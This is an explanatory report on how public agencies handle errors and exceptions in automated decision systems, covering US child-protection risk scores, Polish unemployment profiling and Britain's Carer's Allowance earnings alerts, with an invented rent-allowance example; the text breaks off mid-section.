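# How public agencies govern automated decision systems in practice: escalation, exceptions and informal policy

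## How agencies automate decisions and handle errors and exceptions

Public agencies make a very large number of decisions about individuals and businesses, such as who gets a benefit and how much, who gets a visa, and which business an inspector visits first. Much of this work now runs through automated decision systems, meaning software that makes an official decision about a person or case, or supplies a score, alert or recommendation for one. Some of these systems are old and handle most of the work. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens report in *Automated Discretion* (2020) that computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014 and settled about 90% of the country's 11 million annual tax returns.

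Automated decision systems make mistakes, and agencies also apply them to people whose circumstances the designers never considered. The outcome depends on who notices the problem, who has the power to step in, and whether the agency changes the rule or the code after fixing one person's case.

An invented claim illustrates the terms. Marta receives a rent allowance. The law cuts the allowance by €120 a month for each other adult who "normally lives" in the home, but lets the agency waive the cut where it would cause hardship. Marta's nineteen-year-old son studies in another city and rents a room there all year, but the population register still lists him at her address. The agency's software reads the register, finds a second adult and deducts €120.

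### Three kinds of software

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five types, distinguishing them by technical differences that change what officials, auditors or citizens can do with a system. Three broader groups are enough for tracing errors.

Hand-written rules are the oldest method. A programmer writes out each condition, such as "if the register shows another adult at this address, subtract 120." The benefit platforms of Florida, Texas and California work this way, and Rystrøm and colleagues trace their typical failures to wrongly coded rules. A programmer can in principle find and change the bad line, but this can be hard in practice. Zouridis and colleagues found that even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the process in the Dutch child benefit and income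 tax systems, because staff had been adding to the programs for years.

Statistical models derive their rule from past cases. An agency might train a model on several years of earlier claims, then use it to score how likely each new claim is to involve an undeclared adult in the home. Experts can read how simpler models work, such as a regression with a list of weights. With more complex models, they can only test how the outputs change when the inputs do. Neither kind has a line of code that sets out how to treat a particular group, such as students, so the agency corrects the model by changing its data, retraining it, or changing the score at which a claim goes to an investigator.

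Language models are general-purpose systems that a supplier, usually an outside company, has trained on very large amounts of text. An agency adapts one with written instructions, for example to summarise Marta's letter of complaint or draft the reply. The agency controls the instructions but usually not the training or the timing of new versions, and it may be tempted to trust the supplier's general test results over tests on its own work. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which ran on outside models, wrongly told business owners that employers could take a share of their workers' tips. Asking a language model to explain its answer is a weak check, because the explanation may not match how the model produced the answer. Some agencies are also starting to let language models take actions, such as querying a series of government databases, which requires somebody to supervise the system while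 it runs.

### Deciding and advising

*Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, Putri and Syahrina's review of 21 empirical studies, uses a four-step scale for how much control software has over the final decision. Software that *prepares* would show an official the register entry and leave the rest to them. Software that *suggests* would propose the €120 cut and wait for approval. With *offloading*, the cut takes effect unless somebody intervenes, and with *superseding*, nobody is in a position to intervene.

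These labels describe the formal arrangement, and actual practice can differ. In the early 1980s, Dutch student grant officers were still formally responsible for assessing each application, but according to Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, they merely pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. Software can also shape decisions that people still make, because it often selects which cases reach them. Dutch systems send officials the claims with a fraud flag or a foreign element and settle the rest automatically. Marta's claim would look easy to process because the data are complete and the rule applies cleanly, so no official would see it.

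### Terms for errors and exceptions

A caseworker is any official who handles individual cases, whatever their local job title. The table gives the terms for what caseworkers and their agencies do when an output is wrong or does not fit the case.

| Term | Meaning | In Marta's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion | Legal power to choose between permitted outcomes after considering the person's circumstances | The agency may waive the €120 cut in case of hardship |
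| Override | A decision by an official that departs from the system's output in one case | A caseworker restores the €120 |
| Escalation | Passing a case or a suspected fault to someone with more authority, by rule or by initiative | The caseworker asks a senior adjudicator whether students count |
| Exception | Different treatment for a case or class of cases that the general rule would otherwise cover | The agency waives the cut for all families with an adult child in hospital |
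| Workaround | An unofficial or temporary way of getting the right result when the software cannot produce it | The caseworker types in an invented moving-out date for the son |
| Informal policy | A standard that steers many decisions although nobody has enacted or published it as a rule: staff guidance, habit, a software setting | A team leader's email tells staff to enter 1 September for every student |
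| Formal policy | A standard in a statute, regulation or other officially adopted and published instrument | A new regulation says that students who live away do not count |
| Quality assurance | Routine checking of decisions or software against a stated standard | Reviewers check 200 allowance decisions a month |
| Remediation | Finding the people harmed by an error and correcting their cases, including repayment or compensation | The agency finds the other parents of students and repays them |
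| Model change | Any retraining, replacement, new version or new setting that can alter a system's outputs | The supplier updates the language model that summarises letters |

Discretion and override are easy to confuse, and an agency that does so ends up treating a legal entitlement as a favour. Marta's son does not normally live with her, so the law already entitles her to the full allowance, and the caseworker who restores it is overriding a mistaken decision. If he did live at home and Marta were behind with the rent, waiving the cut would be discretion.

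The word "discretion" also has wider uses. In *Dimensions of Discretion*, Hupe (2013) compares the views of lawyers with those of other disciplines and finds that the concept has many facets. Scholars of bureaucracy often use the word to mean the freedom officials have in practice, whether or not a statute grants it.

The workaround in the table gets Marta the right money by putting a false date on file. Agencies pass their data on, so the false date could affect decisions elsewhere. In the Dutch systems, data that one office produces as a by-product of its work can determine a decision in another.

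### From caseworkers to designers

Most research on this subject starts from *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980), a study of teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal with people directly. Lipsky argues that these workers make policy, although formally they only carry it out. They have too many cases and too little time to treat each person individually, as they were trained to, so they develop routines and shortcuts that together become the policy the public experiences. Welfare offices can keep people from claiming benefits even though few workers openly discourage anyone, and explaining this requires looking at the workers' daily routines. For example, a caseworker with several hundred files who stops telephoning to ask where claimants' grown-up children live, and relies on the register instead, is in effect making a small policy about students.

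Bovens and Zouridis asked what happens to caseworkers' power once the caseworkers are gone. Their main case is the Dutch student grant. For decades officials judged each applicant personally, sometimes badly. One girl got less than a boy would have because she could sew her own clothes, and a department head who saw a student arrive by car decided the student could pay for college. The office began using computers in the 1960s, at first to store data and print. Each step of automation forced it to standardise the step before. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in forms and the computer decided. A person looked at the application only if the student objected.

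They call the old office a street-level bureaucracy and the office where clerks type in forms a screen-level one. In the final stage, a system-level bureaucracy, citizens enter their own data and staff only build and maintain the systems. Almost no discretion over individual cases remains, but designers, legal staff and IT specialists still have to decide what vague legal words mean when they turn the statute into code. The designers of the student grant system coded the travel-expense rules according to one reading of the law, and an administrative court rejected that reading. In Marta's case, somebody decided that "normally lives" means "appears in the register". No legislature voted on that definition, but it applied to every tenant from the day the software went live.

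Automated decisions have the advantage of not depending on what an official happens to notice, such as whether someone came by car. But a program cannot make exceptions. When Dutch speeding fines moved to cameras and fixed penalties in 1990, prosecutors could no longer reduce a fine on the grounds that a road sign had been missing.

Bovens and Zouridis limit the argument to large "decision-making factories" that apply if-then rules to thousands of similar cases, and later research suggests that the shift is incomplete even there. Zouridis and colleagues cite Dutch work which found that frontline discretion survived automation but became harder to see, partly because officials can still choose how to enter the facts. Putri and Syahrina found three patterns in their studies: software curtails discretion, software supports it with better information, or discretion continues because staff ignore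 or work around the system. They report that discretion was curtailed most in employment services and persisted most in policing, though the policing result rests on a single study.

### Why unfamiliar cases go wrong

Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019) argue in *Street–Level Algorithms* that software is rigid because its rules can't be adjusted while it is deciding a case. A caseworker who meets an unusual case can consider the rule's purpose and revise her understanding of it before she decides. Software applies its existing decision boundary, which people can adjust only after the decision, and only if the mistake leads to a complaint or is included in new training data. By then the system may have repeated the error many thousands of times.

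One example comes from YouTube, where software judged which videos were suitable for advertising. It removed advertising from videos with words like "transgender" in the title, treating them as sexual content. When the creators took the word out and changed nothing else, the advertising came back.

Sending doubtful cases to a person helps when the software registers low confidence, but on unfamiliar cases a statistical model often gives wrong answers with high confidence scores. More data does not solve this. Society keeps changing, so past cases stop being a reliable guide, and some combinations of circumstances are so rare that ten or a hundred times as much data might add one more example. Alkhatib and Bernstein therefore favor appeals. They want the reviewer to be independent of whoever or whatever made the first decision, and they suggest showing people the past cases that the software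 treated as similar to theirs, so that they can explain what is different.

The contrast is somewhat generous to the caseworkers. Lipsky argued that overloaded officials stop thinking freshly about each person, so being able to reconsider a rule helps only when they have time. The paper also predates today's language models, and its statement that the most advanced AI systems could not reflect on the purpose of their tasks is out of date. A current model can flag the conflict between Marta's letter and the register, but this doesn't help her if the program that cut her allowance doesn't process letters.

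### The agency's own rules

If designers and managers hold so much of the power, the rules that bind them matter a great deal, and most of those rules are internal. Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, describes an emerging "internal law of administrative algorithms" in the US federal government: the guidelines, procedures and divisions of responsibility by which agencies govern their own software. The sources include presidential orders of 2020 and 2023, a 2021 framework from the Government Accountability Office (the audit body of Congress) and handbooks from individual departments. Haim distils six principles from them:

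- fit the system to the organisation that will use it;
- keep evaluating and updating it;
- use documented and representative data;
- define roles, and keep those who build a system apart from those who evaluate it;
- decide which kinds of error matter most;
- put technical and subject experts on the same team.

Why rely on internal rules when there are courts? Haim's answer is that lawsuits are sporadic and deal with one person's case, while a software fault is systemic. Many people never learn that an algorithm was involved. And only those who lose out will sue, so judges never see the errors in the other direction. Officials inside the agency can see the whole run of decisions, and they can revise a guideline far more easily than a legislature can revise a statute. (How far an agency may go before its software counts as a rule that it should have put out for public comment is a live question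 in American law.)

The same informality makes internal law weak. Courts cannot enforce these documents, staff may resist them, and new leadership can drop them, as happened to the 2023 order in January 2025. Agencies with a backlog tend to cut quality review and move staff to clearing cases, and they have a strong incentive to look good on measures they choose themselves. Sometimes outsiders have to step in, as they did in Michigan, where the unemployment agency's MiDAS system raised fraud accusations fivefold and led to the seizure of wages and bank accounts without adequate notice. A class action ended it and reversed 70% of the fraud findings.

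### What a random check can find

Quality assurance is the part of internal law that should catch faults before claimants have to, and simple arithmetic shows how much to expect of it. Suppose an error affects 0.1% of decisions, one in a thousand. An agency that makes a million decisions a year then gets a thousand of them wrong. Reviewers draw *n* decisions at random. Each has a 0.999 chance of being free of the error, so the chance of finding at least one instance is

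1 − 0.999ⁿ

If a fault affects one decision in 1,000, a random check of 200 decisions has about an 18% chance of including at least one affected decision. The chance rises to about 63% for a check of 1,000, and reaching 95% takes roughly 3,000. A clean result from 200 files is therefore weak evidence that there is no fault. Finding one bad decision is also not the same as finding the fault, because a single case in a thousand looks like an isolated mistake.

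Checking files from the right group helps far more than checking more files. If the error affects only parents of students, who make 2% of claims, and occurs in 5% of their claims, it affects just 0.1% of claims overall. But a sample of 200 files from this group would almost certainly include an instance. To choose that sample, somebody must already suspect that the error is concentrated in this group.

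All of this assumes that reviewers recognise the error when it is in front of them. If they do so with probability *d*, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − 0.001 × *d*)ⁿ

When *d* is one half, a check of 1,000 decisions finds the error about 39% of the time. When the reviewers' checklist rests on the same misreading as the code, *d* is zero and the check never finds the error, however large *n* is. For example, Marta's decision passes if the test is whether the cut matches the register. Reviewers could check all million decisions and report perfect accuracy, because they would be applying the software's misreading instead of the law. Quality checks in Australia missed an unlawful process for penalising job-seekers. Haim notes that a review programme's stated standard may also become laxer over time, possibly in some units of an agency and not in others.

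### From first signal to changed rule

When checks miss a fault, someone harmed by it usually has to report it first. Zouridis and colleagues observe that highly automated agencies expect citizens to report errors and rely on those reports to keep their data accurate. Raso and Adelmant, in *Bureaucracy*, describe the burden this creates. Software moves work onto claimants, employers and others who supply data, and people it flags must prove the flag wrong, often without knowing what it was for. Marta sees only that her rent allowance is €120 short and has to work out that the register is the cause.

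Suppose Marta telephones and the caseworker overrides the cut. Marta is satisfied and the caseworker closes the file, but the agency has no record that anything is wrong with the software. Many faults go unnoticed this way. Twenty caseworkers may each fix a few such claims without learning that others are doing the same. The fault becomes apparent only when somebody counts the overrides or escalates the pattern.

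Staff then have to escalate the problem to someone who can fix it, but the authority to do so is usually divided. A senior adjudicator can interpret "normally lives" but cannot change the code. The IT department or a contractor can change the code but wants an instruction first. Only the ministry can amend the regulation. Meanwhile, the agency still has to handle new claims. It can switch off the automatic cut, send all families with adult children to a caseworker, or circulate the tip about 1 September. Circulating the tip takes the least effort. Because it works, it also removes the pressure for a proper repair, and a team leader's email can become the agency's lasting policy on students.

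Fixing an error properly means changing the software, the regulation or both, but this does not correct past decisions. Correcting those means finding parents who never complained, which old software can make difficult. In the Dutch systems, officials who withdrew a decision sometimes could not delete the code that recorded it. They could only attach a note saying that it was wrong, and other agencies might already have used it.

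Four questions follow a fault along this path, and putting the same four to every case makes it possible to compare a British benefit with a Canadian visa:

1. How did anyone notice the problem?
2. Who had the power to act on it?
3. What did the agency do in the meantime?
4. What changed in the rules or the software?

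## Overriding risk scores: US child protection and Polish job centres

Where software only advises, the caseworker's power to override it is the main protection against a bad output. How well that protection works depends on details such as what other information the caseworker can see and which choice needs a signature or an explanation. Child-protection hotlines in the United States and job centres in Poland both let caseworkers make the final decision, but the caseworkers used that power very differently.

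American child-protection agencies receive reports from teachers, nurses, police officers and relatives about the suspected abuse or neglect of more than seven million children a year. Agencies either screen a report in, which sends someone to investigate the family, or screen it out, which usually ends the matter. They investigate about half of the reports. Wrongly screening out a report can lead to a child's death, while a needless investigation burdens and stigmatises a family.

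### A score from 1 to 20

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced its Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, describes the first version of the model, which the county has since rebuilt. The tool used records on everyone connected with a report: demographic details, earlier contact with child welfare, public welfare, adult and juvenile criminal justice, and behavioural health. Two models, trained on reports from April 2010 to July 2014, estimated how likely each child was to be removed from home and how likely someone was to report the child again.

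The software converted each probability into a score from 1 to 20, with each score covering a twentieth of cases. The caseworker saw only the highest score for any child on either model. If the highest scores were 15 for another report and 17 for removal, the screen showed 17.

Caseworkers could usually screen out a report whatever its score. But if any child's removal score was 18 or more, the software attached a "mandatory" flag, and the caseworker needed a supervisor's approval to screen the report out, but not to screen it in. The flag depended on the removal score alone, so a family could score 19 for the likelihood of another report and have no flag. The law required an investigation of some allegations, including bodily injury and sexual abuse, regardless of the score.

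### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County accidentally showed caseworkers false scores, which would have been unethical to do as an experiment. Some database queries returned zeros where the records held real information, so the software scored some families as if part of their history did not exist. Most of the resulting errors were small. The county discovered the fault some time after launch and was open about it, which allowed Fogliato and colleagues to study what caseworkers had done with the wrong scores. Their paper extends a 2020 study by the same three researchers.

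They were looking for automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when available information shows it is wrong. It can lead to errors of omission, where people fail to act because the system raised no alarm, or errors of commission, where they act on a false alarm. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, where people disregard a useful system because they have seen it make mistakes.

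The researchers compared 12,680 reports from the 19 months before launch with 10,946 from the 17 months after, leaving out cases where caseworkers had no choice. They also calculated what each score should have been. Caseworkers took notice of the tool. The share of reports they screened in rose from 65% to 77% among those that merited a flag and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest.

But caseworkers did not follow the tool blindly, since they screened in reports that merited a flag at about the same rate whether or not the flag appeared. The researchers then compared reports with the same correct score, adjusting for month, allegation type and caseworker. The odds of screening in were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was right.

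This makes sense given which families the fault affected. A query that wrongly returns zero distorts the score most for a family with a long record, so the underestimated cases were probably riskier than their correct scores suggested. The investigations support this. Once caseworkers had screened these families in, the odds that the agency offered services or reopened an earlier case were about 2.8 times as high as for comparable families. The caseworkers had evidently noticed something in the call or the records that the displayed score did not reflect.

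Only 41 reports were false alarms, meaning they carried a flag they did not merit. Caseworkers screened these in more often than similar reports, and the investigations seemed to lead to services less often. This pattern is consistent with errors of commission, but 41 cases are too few to be sure, or to tell whether caseworkers trusted the software or were reluctant to ask a supervisor for a signature.

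It probably helped that the caseworkers could open the underlying records, where the missing history was still visible, and that many had learned the job before the score existed. Fogliato and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. An agency that hides the records to save time, or loses its experienced staff, should not assume its caseworkers will perform as well as these did.

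As with Marta's rent allowance, correcting single cases did little to expose the fault. A caseworker who screened in a family with a low score may simply have thought the model gave too little weight to the family's past. Neither the county nor the researchers could later reproduce the fault.

### Racial gaps

Before the county introduced the tool, caseworkers screened in 68% of reports involving Black children and 59% of other reports. Afterwards the figures were 62% and 53%, so the gap stayed at nine percentage points. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that if the county had screened in the same total number of reports by choosing only those with the highest scores, the figures would have been 66% and 51%, a gap of 15 points.

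Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, found a similar result in four years of screening decisions and interviews with staff. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20-point gap between Black and white children, but the gap was nine points when caseworkers decided. Staff said they weighed the whole situation and allowed for what the algorithm could not take into account.

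Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that caseworkers overrode high scores more readily for Black families. Caseworkers responded to a higher score in much the same way whatever the child's race, and the smaller gap came from the other information they used. A smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better, since nobody can observe the true risk in every family.

It is also unclear whether introducing the tool changed the gap. Fogliato and colleagues found no change, while a 2023 study by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan found that the tool reduced racial disparities in screening, case openings and removals.

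For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) interviewed child-welfare workers and watched them use a risk score. How much the workers relied on it depended on what they knew about the family, what they believed about the tool, and pressure from the organisation. They also knew that the model was predicting something different from what they had to decide. A hotline caseworker judges whether a report shows a child in danger, while the model estimates the chance that the child will later be removed from home. Because these questions differ, some disagreement with the score is reasonable.

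### What caseworkers say about the score

Decision records show that a caseworker disagreed with a risk score, but seldom why. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where small teams screen reports together. The county had randomly assigned teams to work with or without a new risk score. The transcripts cover 41 meetings and 207 reports, some of which had a score.

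Teams discussed the family's history and the new report first, and looked at the score only after forming a view. The score, again from 1 to 20, estimated the chance that the child would be removed from home within two years. That chance was below 5% for scores under 9 and 35% for a score of 20. The model used 460 pieces of data, but nothing from the new report.

When the score matched their view, the teams noted this and moved on. They found mid-range scores useless, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the removal rate for each score, which might have helped, but nobody in the transcripts discussed it.

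Teams gave the most attention to scores that contradicted their own judgement, mostly to explain why the score was wrong. Caseworkers argued that the model gave too much weight to old history or to alcohol, or that it could not take into account that a parent was already seeing a counsellor. Some of these objections were fair, since the model had no access to the current report, but others were guesses. Several caseworkers assumed that parents' criminal records had raised a score, although this model did not use them.

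Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score. One was a score of 16 in a case of alleged physical abuse, and the other a score of 20 in a case of alleged sexual abuse. Both changes were towards investigation. Scores and decisions were not significantly associated across the transcripts. The recordings were made soon after the tool was introduced, when staff had had three hours of training, so later practice may differ.

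Forming a view before seeing the score protects against automation bias, but in Douglas County it also meant that the score had little influence. The researchers saw teams question a score only when they disagreed with it, so a mistake shared by the caseworkers and the model would have gone unchallenged.

### A score available only in the morning

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a similar tool in another large county in the western United States. Because of a technical constraint, the county's case management system could display the score in morning screening sessions but not in the afternoon. The same agency therefore decided similar reports with and without a score, which created something close to an experiment.

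They report that access to the score led teams to screen in somewhat fewer low-risk reports and to move some families from formal investigation to a lighter assessment. These effects faded over time, even though teams consulted the score more often.

These estimates deserve little weight. The abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, which would compare the change in morning decisions after launch with the change in afternoon decisions. But according to the discussion of limitations, unreliable timestamps made this design impossible. The sessions also differed in ways that the score may not explain. After launch, morning teams screened in 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was 11 in both sessions.

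Even the direction of the effect depends on the comparison. Teams screened in 46% of reports when they used the tool and 39% when they did not, but in the paper's simplest regression, tool use lowered the rate by about six percentage points. Vaithianathan also belongs to the Auckland research centre that helped develop Douglas County's tool.

A randomised trial by Grimon and Mills (2025) was more encouraging. According to Haim and Vaithianathan's summary, giving caseworkers a score led to fewer hospital-reported injuries and smaller racial and socio-economic gaps in intervention. Advisory scores can therefore be useful even when they seldom visibly change a decision.

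Haim and Vaithianathan argue that a score may achieve little if staff are free to ignore it, so an agency that wants it to have more effect has to back it with a rule. They suggest that every high-risk report go forward by default unless the team overrides the default and gives its reasons. Poland had already tried requiring staff to give reasons when they disagreed with the software.

### Poland's three profiles

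In 2014 Poland's labour ministry began requiring local job centres to sort unemployed people into three profiles. People in profile I could use job placement and, where justified, a few other services. Those in profile II could get the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs, but could lose all their entitlements if they did not cooperate. Those in profile III did not have to look for work, but they had no right to the regular programmes, and the official alternatives hardly existed in practice.

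*Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) uses internal documents and interviews to reconstruct how the system worked. The system used hand-written rules and a 24-item questionnaire. The software filled in eight items from the person's file, and the caseworker asked the other sixteen, choosing from fixed answers. Each answer or combination of answers earned 0 to 8 points. The software added the points into two totals, for "distance from the labour market" and "readiness" to enter it, multiplied the totals by coefficients and compared the result with fixed boundaries.

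The law required help to be appropriate to a person's needs, but the ministry had tuned the formula to put 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the other two. In 2015 it quietly changed these targets to 70% and 15%, which it expected to affect hundreds of thousands of people. It had done no statistical analysis of what people needed or their chances of finding work.

The main problem in Poland was a lack of money. In 2011 fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people got a place on any programme, while the law gave priority to groups that made up about 90% of the registered unemployed. The ministry could not give orders to the job centres, which belonged to local government, but it controlled their software.

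The questionnaire also went beyond the law. It asked people what they would do to improve their chances of finding work, and the possible answers included working without a contract. The ministry's handbook treated every answer except "I'm not prepared to do anything" as a sign of a good attitude.

Bovens and Zouridis had expected programmers and other designers to gain power when law becomes code. In Poland, ministry officials and job-centre staff agreed on the questions and initial points through discussion. A statistician joined later to help reach the target proportions. A first scored version existed in January 2013, more than a year before parliament passed the law it was supposed to carry out.

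### Why so few caseworkers said no

Polish caseworkers could change the profile that the software proposed. They had to justify the decision if they did so, but not if they accepted the proposal. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, staff corrected fewer than 4% of profiles. (Other accounts put the figure below 1%, but below 4% is the safer statement.)

*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to study the Polish job centres. It found that staff were reluctant to override the system even though they were critical of it, which suggests that automation bias does not fully explain their reluctance. The policy was ambiguous, and the ministry could monitor corrections electronically. Whether staff overrode the system also depended on how local managers passed on the policy, on working conditions, and on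 how much responsibility each caseworker would take for a decision.

Sztandar-Sztanderska's later study of the same system, *How Context Matters* (2025), groups the influences on oversight into four types, relating to policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology. Earlier research focused on the mental shortcuts that make people trust computers too much. The Polish evidence suggests that training caseworkers to be more sceptical would have achieved little, because they were already sceptical.

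Disagreeing with software also takes work. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) draws on two years of observation at an American child-welfare agency. Caseworkers there had to collect the data that the algorithms needed and do extra "repair work" when the tools disrupted decisions, all under time pressure and with limited resources. One simple tool did lead to better outcomes for families, but only after the agency had invested heavily in the conditions for using it properly.

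Some Polish caseworkers who wanted a different profile chose questionnaire answers that would produce it, which was easier than correcting the software's result. This left no correction on file, so the software appeared to have been right, and the official correction rate understates how often staff disagreed with it.

The successful challenge came from outside the job centres. The ministry had kept the formula secret, arguing that unemployed people would manipulate their answers if they knew it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a watchdog, obtained the documents after an administrative court ruled in 2016 that the formula was public information.

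In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal held that the types of personal data used for profiling had to be listed in the statute, not only in a minister's regulation. Because the ruling rested on this procedural ground, parliament could in principle have complied by moving the list into the statute, without changing the points or target proportions. Job centres kept using the system until a later government withdrew it in 2019.

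### Does human oversight legitimise bad systems?

Laws on automated decisions often treat a human decision-maker as a safeguard. The European Union's data protection law, for example, restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world, including material on the Allegheny tool, and concludes that rules requiring human oversight can do harm.

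He argues that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what the rules ask of them, such as spotting a wrong prediction, and that the rules nevertheless make a questionable system look safe. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm because a person makes the final decision, then blame that person when something goes wrong.

Green would replace this with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify its use in writing and show evidence that the proposed human checks work. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not go ahead without approval.

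Allegheny County is a partial exception to the first step. Its caseworkers compensated for scores that were too low, in real cases with serious consequences. But they were experienced and had independent access to the records, and most of the errors were mild. The result shows that human oversight can work under good conditions, but the laws in Green's survey assume much more than that.

The Polish case supports the second step. Caseworkers formally made the final decision, so the ministry could present the system as advice, but no caseworker could change the target proportions or remove the answer about working without a contract. The first step fits Poland less well, because caseworkers could see problems with the system but lacked a practical way to act on them.

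Green's remedy would probably have helped in Poland, where the public could comment on the draft law but not on the formula or the proportions behind it. Officials would have had to justify in writing why 20% of unemployed people should go into profile III before anyone had assessed their needs. The remedy would have helped less in Allegheny County, where the fault appeared in live data after the county had approved the tool. Agencies therefore also need to check systems after launch.

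The demand for evidence is reasonable, but agencies have to plan ahead to meet it. Douglas County assigned its teams at random and recorded their discussions, but the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied could not reliably determine afterwards which reports had gone to a morning session.

### What an override rate can and cannot show

Often, the only figure agencies can offer as evidence of human oversight is the share of system outputs that staff override. A low rate alone cannot show whether the system is accurate or nobody is checking it.

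Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of those wrong outputs that staff override, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they override by mistake. Then

override rate = *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Three invented agencies, each choosing between two possible outcomes, could all report a rate of 4%:

| Agency | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs that staff override | Correct outputs that staff override | Override rate | Wrong final decisions |
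|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 100% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 10% | 1.4% | 4% | 28% |
| C | 0% | none to override | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Agency A has excellent oversight. Agency B misses nine errors in ten, and agency C's staff would get better results if they didn't override the software.

The override rate becomes informative once somebody has measured the system's accuracy separately, for example by having independent reviewers decide a random sample of cases without seeing the output. If they find that 30% of outputs are wrong and staff override only 4%, at least 26% of all cases contain an error that nobody corrected. Poland could not have done this calculation with its correction rate, because the ministry had never established what people needed and so there was no agreed standard for judging whether a profile was wrong.

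Staff can also agree with a system without being influenced by it. In Allegheny County, caseworkers screened in 65% of the reports that merited a flag before the score existed, and 77% after its launch. If nothing else changed, the tool altered about 12 in every 100 of these decisions. In Douglas County, teams often agreed with a score that had played no part in their decision.

This makes it risky to compare override rates between agencies. Allegheny caseworkers screened out about 23% of the reports that merited a flag, while Polish staff corrected fewer than 4% of profiles. Part of the difference may come from the rules about signatures and explanations, and part from workarounds that the Polish figure leaves out. What counts as an override also depends on which recommendations the software can make, and an agency can change those. US immigration officials, for example, removed one of the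 recommendations their detention software was permitted to make.

An agency cannot easily tell whether an override was right, especially when a caseworker screens a family out. If she screens in a family despite a low score, the investigation will show whether the family needed help. But nobody investigates a family she screens out despite a high score, so the agency learns of a mistake only if someone reports the family again or a child is hurt.

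A more useful record would include the caseworker's view before seeing the score, the score, the final decision and the reason for it, even when the caseworker agreed with the software. It would also show which cases staff override. In Allegheny County, the missing data made some families with long histories look less risky than they were. Counting overrides by length of family record might have shown that caseworkers repeatedly screened in such families despite low scores, which would have given the county a reason to check its database queries.

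## Britain's Carer's Allowance: incorrect guidance and uninvestigated alerts

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had sound data, unlike Allegheny County, where caseworkers compensated for scores based on missing data. The DWP's software compared benefit claims with tax records and issued an alert when a carer might be earning too much to qualify, but for years staff investigated only about half of the alerts. When they did investigate, they calculated what the carer owed using guidance that misstated the law.

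Carer's Allowance is a weekly payment to people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after someone on a disability benefit. It cost £3.7 billion in 2023–24 and went to more than 900,000 people, according to the National Audit Office's *Carer's Allowance* (2024). Carers may also have a paid job, as long as their earnings after tax, national insurance and certain expenses stay within a weekly limit, which is meant as a rough check that the job leaves enough time for caring. The limit was £151 until April 2025, when it rose to £196. It is now £204, according to Turner's *John Healey to end Carer's Allowance cliff edge with taper* (2026).

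### One pound over the limit

In December 2024 a carer who earned £151 in a week received the full allowance of £81.90. A carer who earned a penny more was entitled to nothing for that week. The debt therefore depends on how many weeks the carer was over the limit, and not on how far over:

debt = weeks over the limit × weekly allowance

Here is what happens at those rates to a carer who earns £152 every week and hears nothing from the department:

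| Time before anyone checks | Total earned above the limit | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | £4 | £327.60 |
| 26 weeks | £26 | £2,129.40 |
| 1 year | £52 | £4,258.80 |
| 2 years | £104 | £8,517.60 |

The department often added a £50 civil penalty for failing to report the change.

Real cases look much like the table. The *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (Sayce, 2025), which the government commissioned in December 2024, describes a carer who had to repay more than £10,000. In one of the years concerned, the carer had earned an average of 48p a week over the limit, or about £25 for the year. The carer had asked the department whether to report every weekly change, and staff had said to report only significant ones.

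Between 2019 and 2024 the department detected earnings-related overpayments to one in five claimants who had paid work. The true share could be considerably higher, because the department never examined many of the warnings it received. The charity Carers UK estimates that earnings-related overpayments have totalled at least £357 million since 2019.

### How the alerts worked

British employers report each wage payment to the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC). In autumn 2018 the department introduced the Verify Earnings and Pensions service, which let staff look up these records and sent them an alert when a claimant started a job or earned more than the limit. The service covered a claim only if a caseworker had manually registered an interest in it.

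The software automatically discarded some alerts, such as those for claims that had ended, and put the rest in a queue. Many of the queued alerts were harmless. The carer might already have reported the job, or have expenses that brought their earnings back under the limit. Staff investigated 50,000 alerts in 2022–23 and found or prevented an overpayment in 12,600 of them. Staff therefore had to check each case before stopping a payment. The importance of this check became clear when HMRC suspended Child Benefit based on travel data.

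A simple algorithm determined which alert a caseworker saw next. It ranked alerts by how likely they were to change an award, using only the type of alert and how often the employer paid the carer. It did not take into account how far earnings exceeded the limit, because any excess ended entitlement. It also did not rank cases by how much harm a delay would cause.

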